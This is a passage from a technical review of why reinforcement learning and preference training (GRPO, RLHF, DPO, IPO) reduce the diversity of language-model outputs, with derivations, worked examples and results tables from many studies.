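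Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the divergence within a restricted family of policies, but they acknowledge that their experiment doesn't distinguish between two explanations. Each divergence may have a different best fit, or may lead training along a different path. They suggest testing this by raising α from a low value during training. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, the path would matter. The near-equal rewards at high α also expose the policy to sampling noise, which can narrow it even when the best fit would not require it.

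*Beyond Mode Collapse* adds a matching term to GRPO. For each group of sampled answers, the method computes a target from their rewards and compares it with the policy's relative preferences among those answers. On a set of hard optimization problems in text form, this raised solution quality from 40.1% to 43.9% of a near-optimal standard. With images, quality rose from 38.4% to 43.1%.

The new term is a mean squared error, which the paper presents as an approximation to forward KL and uses because forward KL can produce enormous gradients. Swapping the target and the policy leaves a squared error unchanged, so it has no forward or reverse direction. It also can't restore an answer that the policy has stopped sampling, because that answer never appears in a group. The gains are evidence for matching a distribution of rewards, but they don't show that forward KL is better than reverse KL.

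### Changing the penalty to the reference model

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, changed the penalty instead. Before training, they sampled eight answers to each prompt and set aside the prompts that the model already answered well, which for Llama 3.1 meant at least six correct answers out of eight. They trained on the remaining prompts with a reward and no penalty. On the prompts they had set aside, they used only a penalty for diverging from the reference model, calculated from a saved correct answer. For this penalty, they tried forward KL and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint.

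The 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on the Bird dataset to write database queries, then tested on Bird, on Spider (another set of database questions), and on six sets of mathematics problems. The mathematics column averages pass@k scores, with k between 8 and 64 depending on the set.

| Training | Bird, most likely answer (%) | Bird, pass@16 (%) | Spider, pass@16 (%) | Mathematics (%) |
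|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.35 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.37 |
| Reverse KL penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.45 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 60.98 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 60.23 |

Reverse and forward KL gave almost the same pass@16 on Bird, the training task. The large differences were on tasks the model hadn't trained on, so the forward-KL term seems to have done more to prevent forgetting than to preserve alternative answers on Bird.

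That fits how the term works. Li and colleagues call it a rehearsal mechanism because it keeps training the model on the reference model's correct answers. The mastered prompts have no reward in the objective, so on them the term is a forward-KL fit to those answers, much like a round of expert iteration. GX-Chen and colleagues' objection to reversing the penalty doesn't apply to those prompts. But the result doesn't show that reversing an ordinary penalty would have the same effect when the same prompt also has a reward.

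The amount of rehearsal also mattered. When Li and colleagues used every training prompt for both purposes, pass@16 rose to 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but the accuracy of the most likely answer on Bird fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's. They suspect that many of the saved answers were lucky successes on problems the model usually got wrong.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* also changed the penalty, while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, but its experiments favoured the opposite direction, reverse KL. With one common way of estimating the divergence, the reverse penalty gave a higher pass@16 on five of six tests. It scored 84.8% against 75.6% on MATH500 and 32.2% against 22.3% on AIME 2024, but only 11.8% against 18.9% on AIME 2025. The paper suggests that forward KL kept entropy higher than is useful for mathematics, but doesn't test this.

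The results may also conflict with those of Li and colleagues because the samples came from different models. Li and colleagues measured forward KL on answers from the reference model, so an answer that the policy had almost stopped producing could still appear in training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* estimated it from the policy's own samples, where such an answer would hardly ever appear. This estimate is correct on average, but it depends on rare samples with very large weights.

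The scores also depended heavily on details of the estimator. When the researchers subtracted an average from the penalty, a common way to reduce noise, the reverse version's score on MATH500 fell from 84.8% to 68.3%. The forward version's score barely changed, at 75.2%, and was then the higher of the two.

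## How finite samples narrow equally good answers

Exact reweighting preserves the ratio between two equally rewarded answers, yet trained models often lose one of them. In GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment with random integers, some runs settled on the number that the starting model gave less often. The exact results assume unlimited samples, whereas real training may use only eight or 16 answers per prompt at a time. Chance differences in such a small sample can change the policy permanently. Gradient training adds to the problem by most strongly reinforcing whichever correct answer turns up most often.

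### Drift without any preference

Suppose a checker accepts A, B and C from the four-answer example and rejects D. After filtering, A, B and C have shares of 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125. In each further round, the policy generates N accepted answers, and a refit sets each answer's new share to its frequency in that sample.

In N samples, an answer with share p appears Np times on average, so its expected share doesn't change. But the actual count varies, so the new share has variance p(1 − p)/N. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, proves this for a simple model of word frequencies. The process is the same as neutral drift in genetics, where gene variants spread or disappear by chance in a finite population.

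Let H be the chance that two answers drawn from the policy differ, which is 1 − Σ p². After a refit, two draws copy the same one of the N samples with probability 1/N, and then they are identical. Otherwise they copy two separate samples, which differ with the old probability H. So on average

H after one round = (1 − 1/N) × H before

In the example, H starts at 0.53. With N = 8, it falls to 0.27 after five rounds and 0.14 after ten, while with N = 64 it is still 0.45 after ten. C has a 34% chance of not appearing in the first sample when N = 8, and about a 0.02% chance when N = 64. If it doesn't appear, an exact refit gives it a probability of zero, so it can never return.

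Eventually only one answer is left. Since expected shares never change, that answer must be A in 62.5% of runs, B in 25% and C in 12.5%. Averaged over many runs, the proportions stay the same, even though every run has collapsed to one answer. Drift can therefore produce runs that end on the less likely integer.

This calculation assumes that each prompt has its own policy, so learning from one prompt doesn't affect the others. It also assumes an exact refit, but real networks refit inexactly and can lose variety more slowly or faster than drift predicts. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found that two kinds of sequence-generating network lost variety more slowly because they gave some probability to items missing from their training sample. An image generator lost it faster, going from thirty kinds of image to one within 15 generations. *Who Pays for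 the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) reports that OPT-125m, a small pretrained language model, lost more than drift predicts at the first copy and less afterwards.

Adding fresh data limits the loss of diversity. Gilestro shows that if each round adds m samples from a fixed source, H settles at roughly 2m/(2m + 1) of the source's value, provided that m is small compared with N. One fresh sample per round preserves about two thirds of the source's diversity and ten preserve 95%, however large the rest of the sample is. For a language model, the fixed source could be correct answers from the reference model. Preserving a particular rare answer takes many more fresh samples than these averages suggest, because an answer that makes up a ten-thousandth of the source will seldom be among ten fresh samples.

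### Gradient steps that favour the leader

Unlike drift, the gradient methods that most developers use favour some answers over other equally good ones. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, analyse GRPO for a softmax policy, which has a separate score, z(y), for each answer and makes π(y) proportional to e^z(y).

GRPO samples K answers, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Every correct answer in the group then has the same advantage, A⁺, and the advantages sum to zero. If a correct answer y appears N(y) times, one gradient step with learning rate η changes its score by

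η × N(y) × A⁺

The log-ratio of two answers is the difference between their scores, and N(y) is K π(y) on average. Treating A⁺ as fixed, the expected change in log[π(y₁)/π(y₂)] for two correct answers is therefore

η A⁺ K [π(y₁) − π(y₂)]

Suppose a checker gives A, B and C from the earlier example a reward of 1 and D a reward of 0, and ten samples contain five As, two Bs, one C and two Ds. The mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so A⁺ is 0.5. With η = 0.1, the scores of A, B and C rise by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and D's falls by 0.40. The ratio of A to B grows from 2.5 to 2.9. C is correct and its score rises, but its probability falls from 0.100 to 0.095 because A's score rises by more.

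Lochab and colleagues' conclusion that the gap widens at an accelerating rate holds only while A⁺ stays large. If a share p of the group is correct, A⁺ is √[(1 − p)/p], so it falls from 1 when half the samples are correct to 0.33 at 90% and 0.10 at 99%. A group with no wrong answers does not change the model. Sinha and colleagues described the same feedback, which slows for the same reason.

In a simulation, Lochab and colleagues gave a softmax policy 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, and trained it with GRPO for 300 steps. When the probabilities of the correct outputs started in the ratio 4:2:1 or 1.5:1.2:1, the policy collapsed onto the most likely one in all five runs at each ratio. When they started equal, every run still collapsed onto a single output, but the output varied. It was the same one in three runs and each of the other two in one run. Early sampling happened to favor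 one output, and the gradient then reinforced it.

Noise alone can also narrow the answers, without this feedback. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer network to find paths through a graph, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. They did not subtract a mean reward, so training kept changing the policy even once all sampled paths were valid. At that point the expected change in each score is zero, yet they prove that the expected distance from an even spread over valid steps can't fall. In their experiment, the model eventually produced only one path for each pair of points. A KL penalty preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy. Under GRPO, this drift would stop at perfect accuracy, because the advantages would all be zero.

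### Answers too rare to sample

If an answer has probability p, the chance that it appears at least once among K samples is 1 − (1 − p)^K, or about Kp when p is well below 1/K. With K = 8, an answer with probability 0.01 appears in about 8% of groups, and one with probability 0.001 appears in fewer than 1%. When an answer doesn't appear, its score stays the same while training raises the scores of competing answers.

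The loss below this threshold can be reversed, although Lochab and colleagues call it irreversible. The answer with probability 0.001 would still appear after about 125 groups on average if its probability held steady, though few training runs return to the same prompt that many times. It can also gain probability without appearing, if training lowers the probability of a wrong answer that the model gives most of the time.

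In *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a related effect that they call selection bias. In their model of training, developers sample answers from the base model and give a reward of 1 to the correct ones they find and 0 to every other answer, including correct answers that nobody sampled. A correct answer that was already common is therefore more likely to be rewarded. With ten samples from the four-answer reference model, the chance of finding each answer is 99.9% for A, 89% for B and 65% for C. If A is found but C is not, and β is 0.1, the KL-regularized target divides C's probability relative to A by about 22,000.

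Their second effect, reinforcement bias, doesn't explain any narrowing. Gai and colleagues prove that when training has access to every correct answer, each one gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. They say this sharpens the distribution, but it multiplies every correct answer's probability by the same factor. When filtering removes D, for example, A gains 0.125, B 0.05 and C 0.025, which is a 25% increase for each. Gai and colleagues' own measure of diversity among correct answers, which adjusts for the answers' total probability, gives the same value before and after.

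Their remedy, which doesn't depend on that argument, subtracts γ log π0(y) from the reward of correct answers only, so rarer ones get a larger reward. If γ equals β, the target gives equal probability to every correct answer found in training, much as MARA does. They report gains of up to 6.7% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They also found that an entropy bonus on all answers helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but hurt on MATH500, whose problems have fewer.

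### A penalty for uneven shares

Lochab and colleagues' own remedy is to penalize the forward KL divergence from a uniform distribution over the correct answers to the policy's distribution over them. In practice, this shifts some of the weight that GRPO gives equally to each correct sample towards the less likely correct samples. They trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model, and averaged the scores over five tests.

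| Model | Pass@1, GRPO (%) | Pass@1, with penalty (%) | Pass@64, GRPO (%) | Pass@64, with penalty (%) | Pass@64, best rival remedy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.75 | 39.71 | 74.81 | 78.27 | 77.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.38 | 47.62 | 79.69 | 83.30 | 83.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.05 | 33.94 | 68.37 | 73.19 | 72.40 |

The gain over plain GRPO is a consistent 3.5 to 4.8 points of pass@64, but the lead over the best of five rival remedies is under one point. Correct solutions to the same problem also had fewer equations in common, as the average share of expressions that appeared in only one solution rose from 0.182 to 0.215. There are no scores for the models before this training, so it is unclear how much of their original coverage survived.

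A plain entropy bonus would be simpler, but it leaves some probability on wrong answers. With a bonus of weight τ, each wrong answer keeps e^(−1/τ) times the probability of a correct one. That factor is tiny, but there are vastly more wrong texts than correct ones, so Lochab and colleagues are not quite right that a small enough bonus spreads probability evenly over correct answers and leaves none on wrong ones. In their simulation, the bonus did move probability to wrong outputs. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the best of four settings raised average pass@64 by only 0.19 points over GRPO.

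### Learning shared between prompts

The simulation needed hundreds of updates on one prompt, but in Lochab and colleagues' runs on the two DeepSeek models, each training problem came up only twice, with eight samples each time. Two updates can't change the balance between correct answers to one problem much, so most of the narrowing probably comes from the network applying what it learns on some problems to others.

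Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found direct evidence of this. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with GRPO on mathematics problems and counted every answer the models sampled during training. They compared these with the same number of samples from the original models, before GRPO. The models being trained solved problems faster at first, but the original models eventually solved more of the training problems.

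During training, the models also came to give fewer different final answers than the untrained models, including on problems they had never solved. All the samples for such a problem have failed, so GRPO gives them zero advantage and their rewards don't change the policy. If training on one prompt did not affect the others, the answers to these problems would have stayed as varied as before. The lost answers were all wrong, but a model that tries fewer different answers is less likely to find the right one.

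Song and colleagues reduced the loss of diversity by penalizing answers that repeat within a group. Late in training, the Qwen model gave an average of 5.39 different answers in eight attempts at an unsolved problem, compared with 4.81 under plain GRPO. On solved problems, the average was 2.28 with both methods.

### Base models at large k

Pass@k shows this loss as fewer problems solved. Yue and colleagues (2025) argued that RLVR doesn't extend what a model can solve, because base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions when k is large. They reported the loss on AIME problems at k = 1,024. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found the same pattern at smaller k when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes (epochs) through the training problems. The last column for each test shows their method, Bayesian Boundary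 Gating (BBG).

| k | MATH-500, base (%) | MATH-500, GRPO (%) | MATH-500, BBG (%) | AIME 2025, base (%) | AIME 2025, GRPO (%) | AIME 2025, BBG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.5 | 77.5 | 75.6 | 7.4 | 10.8 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 86.3 | 16.0 | 19.1 | 20.7 |
| 8 | 88.2 | 86.6 | 89.4 | 20.9 | 22.6 | 26.2 |
| 16 | 90.8 | 88.3 | 91.6 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 32.0 |
| 64 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 94.8 | 36.9 | 36.2 | 46.8 |
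| 256 | 96.2 | 93.0 | 96.6 | 53.3 | 46.7 | 63.3 |

The base model overtakes the GRPO-trained model between four and eight attempts on MATH-500, and at about 16 attempts on AIME 2025. Because AIME has only 30 problems, the gap there at k = 256 attempts is two problems, compared with 16 problems on MATH-500.

Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to overtraining. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. One success in eight attempts suggests that p is about 1/8, which makes pass@256 effectively 1. Further training on that problem can still raise pass@1 but not pass@256, and it keeps concentrating the policy. On two harder tests, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

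The estimate from eight attempts is rough. A problem with p = 0.01 sometimes produces a success by luck, though its pass@256 is only 92%. One with p = 0.05 produces no success in eight attempts about two thirds of the time, though 256 attempts would almost certainly solve it. BBG allows for this uncertainty by giving the most weight to problems with no successes, less to those with one to three, and none to the rest. With BBG, pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four tests, but pass@1 was somewhat lower than with GRPO. Stopping after five epochs recovered part of the loss without a new method.

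Drift and softmax amplification still cause the loss of diversity, and overtrained problems are the ones where they do harm without improving coverage. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the losses occur on problems the base model solves only with many attempts, where answers too rare to sample should matter most.

### Whether RLVR extends ability

A model can solve fewer problems overall after training and still solve some that it couldn't before. Chen and colleagues tracked 265 held-out problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The trained model solved 70 of them after two epochs but only 38 after 20. By then it also failed to solve 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

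Some of these changes are due to chance. If training had no effect on a problem and there was one success in the combined 512 attempts, that success would come from the trained model half the time. Five successes would all come from the trained model only about 3% of the time. Three of the 38 gains rested on five or more successes, compared with 32 of the 152 losses. The evidence for lost problems is therefore much stronger than for new ones. However, training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

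Part of the dispute is about what "can solve" means. An ordinary language model gives every text some probability, so failing 256 times doesn't prove that it could never produce a solution. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts fails all 256 about 77% of the time. If training raises its success rate to one in ten, the set of possible answers hasn't changed, so by that standard the model has gained no new ability, but someone with a budget of 20 attempts would say it can now solve the problem.

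Other studies support both readings. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that RLVR changed a model's outputs without reshaping its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *LUMOS* (2026) attributes the gains to new reasoning ability in smaller models and mostly to more efficient sampling at 32 billion parameters. But its evidence comes from comparing accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar problems, and a model could improve on unfamiliar problems just by more often giving correct answers it could already produce.

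*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that choosing training problems by what a model can solve in many attempts extends its capacity. It also cites work in which longer, carefully controlled training, as in ProRL, had the same effect. The AUXSPEC model is strong evidence for this view, since at 256 attempts it gained far more problems from reinforcement learning than it lost. So a decline at large k is common under standard recipes, but right-or-wrong rewards don't make it unavoidable.

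## Rewards learned from human comparisons

Unlike a right-or-wrong checker, a reward model trained on people's comparisons rarely gives two answers exactly the same score. When β is small, a slight preference for one phrasing can decide which answer the language model keeps producing.

### From choices to reward gaps

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each answer a score and relates the scores to people's choices:

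P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(r(y₁) − r(y₂))])

The RLHF reward models described earlier use this rule, in which the reward gap equals the log-odds of preferring y₁. Training picks the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. In the four-answer example, C's reward is 0.2 higher than A's. If those rewards are Bradley–Terry scores, labelers would prefer C to A only about 55% of the time.

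The target distribution of RLHF multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by exp(reward gap/β). If a share p of labelers prefers the first answer, that factor is [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β). Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive an equivalent formula and say β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1.

| Share preferring the first answer | Reward gap | Change in ratio at β = 0.1 | Change in ratio at β = 0.01 |
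|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | × 1.5 | × 55 |
| 55% | 0.20 | × 7.4 | × 520 million |
| 80% | 1.39 | × 1 million | × 10⁶⁰ |

Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms. People have no strong preference between them, but the optimal policy uses one nearly all the time. When labelers disagree about politics, the same math amplifies the majority opinion.

Even when two answers are equally good, their estimated rewards will probably differ. If 100 labelers compare them, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of about 0.2. At β = 0.1, an error of that size changes the ratio of the answers' probabilities by a factor of 7.4.

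This amplification comes from the small weight on the KL penalty, though Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the penalty itself. At β = 1, the same penalty would turn an 80–20 preference between two equally likely answers into an 80–20 policy.

### Raters' preference for familiar text

Noise favours one answer or another at random. A bias shared by many raters pushes in the same direction every time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, and they call this typicality bias. They model it by adding a term to the reward:

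r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π0(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness and α is the strength of the bias. The reference model's log-probability stands in for familiarity. Putting this reward into the target formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π0(y)^(1 + α/β) exp[r_true(y)/β]

If α is above zero, the exponent on π0 is above one, so the target is a sharpened copy of the reference model. Two equally useful answers no longer keep their original ratio, and the one that was already more common gains. (The bonus for rare correct answers that Gai and colleagues proposed has the same form with the opposite sign, so it could cancel the bias.)

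In the four-answer example with β = 0.1, the effect is large:

| α | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.347 | 0.139 | 0.513 | 0.0003 |
| 0.05 | 0.522 | 0.132 | 0.345 | 0.0003 |
| 0.57 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.0002 | 0.000 |

At α = 0.57, the policy almost always answers A, although C is more useful.

That value comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and for overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating, and tested whether the answer that was more probable under a base model also got the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer's chance of getting the higher helpfulness rating was 17 to 19 percentage points greater when the difference in probability was one standard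 deviation above average than when it was one below. With all 28,283 pairs and a statistical adjustment for correctness, the estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

They also checked four other preference datasets against five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence, because the comparison didn't control for quality, and better answers may be more probable. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the four datasets, UltraFeedback, so human psychology can't directly explain the result there. Even in HelpSteer, two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and a clearer answer may be both more probable and more helpful.

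The estimate of α doesn't support an exponent of 6.7 for long answers. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole answer, but Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token. If two equally useful answers of 100 tokens differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token, their total log-probabilities differ by 10. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the bias then multiplies their ratio by e⁵⁷, or about 6 × 10²⁴, if we use the totals. If we use the per-token averages, as the experiment did, it multiplies the ratio by only 1.8. At β = 0.01 that factor would be about 300, so the bias can still matter.

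Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove the bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, because the reward is meant to reproduce raters' choices.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, a remedy that needs no retraining. The user asks, for example, for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, instead of one joke. They reason that a collapsed model gives its most likely reply to any prompt, so a request for one joke gets the most typical joke. The most likely reply to a request for a distribution is a list of jokes with probabilities, which can resemble the distribution the model learned in pretraining.

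In creative writing, this raised semantic diversity to 1.6–2.1 times its level under direct prompting. Larger models gained more. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, its probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to each state's frequency in a large pretraining corpus, with a KL divergence of 0.12.

The test closest to the theory measured the diversity of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model on a poetry task at successive stages of training. The base model scored 45.4%. With direct prompting, the score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO. Verbalized sampling kept it at about 30% after both stages. After DPO, verbalized sampling retained 67% of the base model's diversity, compared with 24% for direct prompting.

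These results show that the fine-tuned model can still produce many of the missing answers, but they are weak evidence that typicality bias caused the loss. Verbalized sampling could work just as well if a small β or sampling noise had caused it. Most of the drop under direct prompting also came before DPO, during supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't use comparisons. A better test would remove the typicality term from the reward, retrain the model and see whether variety returns. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting reward models to future work.

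It is also unclear how much the probabilities add to asking for a list. Human judges rated the diversity of pairs of outputs from 1 to 4. For jokes, the average was 1.83 with direct prompting, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with verbalized sampling, so the list accounted for nearly all of the gain. For stories, the averages were 2.74, 2.76 and 3.06, so the probabilities seem to have helped. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no general advantage for verbalized sampling on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, a plain request for all answers reached 92.8% coverage, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized prompt and 87.2% for a version adapted to the plain request's format. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the adapted version did slightly better than the plain request, at 93.8% against 92.4%.

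### DPO and one-sided comparisons

DPO skips the reward model, but its loss comes from the same target. Rafailov and colleagues solved the target formula for the reward:

r(y) = β log [π*(y)/π0(y)] + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z for a real model, because it sums over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and β log Z is the same in both, so it cancels. Replacing π* with the policy being trained gives the probability that the policy implies for each recorded choice. DPO minimizes the negative logarithm of that probability:

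loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w)/π0(y_w)] − β log [π(y_l)/π0(y_l)])

Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). In the four-answer example with β = 0.1, the target raises the ratio of C to A from 0.2 to 1.48, a factor of 7.4. The logarithm of 7.4 is 2, multiplying by β gives 0.2, and σ(0.2) is 55%, the preference we started from.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even when the Bradley–Terry model describes raters badly, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. Their main objection applies when the rewards aren't finite. If every recorded comparison favours y_w over y_l, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows, so the optimum gives y_l a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

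Such one-sided data can easily arise by chance. If 80% of people prefer one answer, three raters will all choose it 51% of the time, and a pair with only one rater is always one-sided. *VPO* (2024) makes the same point about a single pair, for which DPO increases the reward margin without limit.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think RLHF is less exposed because developers regularize the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. This gives fairly little protection when β is small. If regularization limits the reward gap between two responses to 3, which corresponds to a 95% preference, the target policy at β = 0.1 still changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of about 10 trillion. In practice, early stopping also keeps DPO from reaching its extreme optimum.

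Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the preference probability itself. An answer's reward becomes its chance of beating a randomly chosen comparison answer, which can't exceed 1. The loss for a pair is

(log [π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − log [π0(y_w)/π0(y_l)] − 1/(2β))²

so training aims for a fixed change in the log-ratio and stops there. If two answers start out equally likely and one always wins, IPO gives the winner a probability of 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1. DPO's optimum gives it 100% in both cases. In a simulation with three answers, each pair compared once and one answer winning both of its comparisons, DPO converged to that answer at every β tested. IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large.

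A fixed change has a drawback too. At β = 0.1 it multiplies the ratio by e⁵, or about 148. It follows from a result in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) that if the reference model made the rejected answer more than 148 times as likely as the preferred one, a policy with zero loss would still favour the rejected answer. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) raises a different problem with both IPO and DPO. Their losses control the ratio between two answers but not how far each answer's own probability moves.

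### Probability that moves outside the pair

Suppose labelers compare only A and C. Any policy in which C is 1.48 times as likely as A fits their choices perfectly at β = 0.1. The target policy does this by giving A a probability of 0.347 and C 0.513. A policy that gives A 0.040, C 0.059 and the poor answer D the remaining 0.901 fits just as well. Comparisons that include B and D would rule out this second policy, but no dataset compares more than a tiny fraction of possible texts.

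In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study real models in which training makes the preferred answer itself less likely. They call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the probability moves to answers that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

One experiment used DPO to train small models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "Maybe", "No" and "Never" became more likely. IPO produced similar results.

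DPO can make a preferred token less probable even as it widens that token's lead over the rejected one, because of how a network scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with another that represents the context. DPO moves the context vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. Suppose the preferred token "No" is (1, 0), the rejected token "Never" is (1, −1) and "Yes" is (−1, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (0, 1), so the negative meaning they share cancels out. A step in that direction lowers the score of "Never", leaves "No" unchanged and raises "Yes", so the probability of "No" can fall.

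The problem also appeared when Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on comparisons meant to make it refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers.

Displacement doesn't necessarily make a model less varied, since the probability may spread over many answers. But it means the target formula can't predict which answers DPO will favour when the comparisons cover few of them. RLHF is partly protected because the policy generates its own answers during training and the reward model scores any that become common.

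### Training for variety

One way to reduce the loss of diversity is to choose the comparisons differently. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (DivPO), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to each prompt and score them with a reward model. DivPO then pairs the most unusual of the good answers with the most common of the bad ones, whereas ordinary DPO would pair the best answer with the worst. A threshold, ρ, sets how far below the top score an answer can be and still count as good. The loss is the same as in DPO, with β = 0.1.

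In one test, models had to invent a random person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Diversity was the number of distinct values divided by the number of validly formatted outputs, averaged over the three attributes.

| Training | Diversity (%) | Valid outputs (%) | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 24.1 | 45.5 | 0.141 |
| DPO, fixed data | 20.4 | 99.3 | 0.142 |
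| DPO, fresh samples during training | 8.5 | 100.0 | 0.139 |
| DivPO, fresh samples during training | 54.1 | 99.8 | 0.141 |

The paper's main reported gain, 45.6%, is the difference in percentage points between the last two rows. The starting model's score is inflated, because it had fewer than half as many valid outputs and a smaller sample contains fewer repeats. Even so, after DPO with fresh samples, the model produced only about 850 distinct values per attribute in 10,000 attempts, compared with about 1,100 before training, despite having twice as many valid outputs. Every valid output earned the same reward, so differences in reward between valid answers can't explain this loss. The loss looks more like the narrowing among equally good answers that finite samples and gradient steps produce.

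On a second task, choosing five keywords for a story, DivPO with ρ = 30% produced keywords that were 74.6% more diverse than DPO's, with a 6.4% lower quality score. The diversity gain shrank when the starting Llama model turned the keywords into full paragraphs. The paragraphs from DivPO's keywords contained 15% more distinct words than those from DPO's, and their quality score was about 2% lower. Raising the threshold ρ increased diversity and lowered quality.

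Slocum and colleagues instead change the objective. Their Soft Preference Learning weights the entropy bonus inside the KL penalty by λ, which can be set separately from β. The resulting target is the usual one raised to the power β/λ and normalized, the same target GX-Chen and colleagues found for an added entropy bonus. When λ is larger than β, the method flattens the probabilities of whole answers while keeping their order. Raising the sampling temperature flattens each token's probabilities separately and soon produces nonsense.

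The experiments used 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. In chat, Soft Preference Learning balanced diversity and quality better than DPO with a higher temperature on all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. On hard GSM8K problems, it solved 10% more than DPO within 128 attempts and matched DPO's 128-attempt result after 84. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best.

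Quality also fell when λ was large. In theory, λ = 1 would reproduce the split in labelers' preferences, but the best results came from values between β and 1. Slocum and colleagues suspect this is because the data are noisy. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset behind the chat experiments, and much of that disagreement may be random error. If so, favouring the majority corrects mistakes that a policy matching the recorded split would reproduce. It is impossible to tell from the comparisons alone whether a choice was careless or reflected a real difference in taste.

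## Measured loss of output diversity

The probabilities in the four-answer example are known, but a real model has too many possible answers to list, so researchers draw a few samples and score how much they differ. Fine-tuning usually lowers these scores, but studies disagree about which stage of training is responsible and how much the loss of diversity matters. Some of that disagreement comes from how diversity is scored.

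### Four measures of variety

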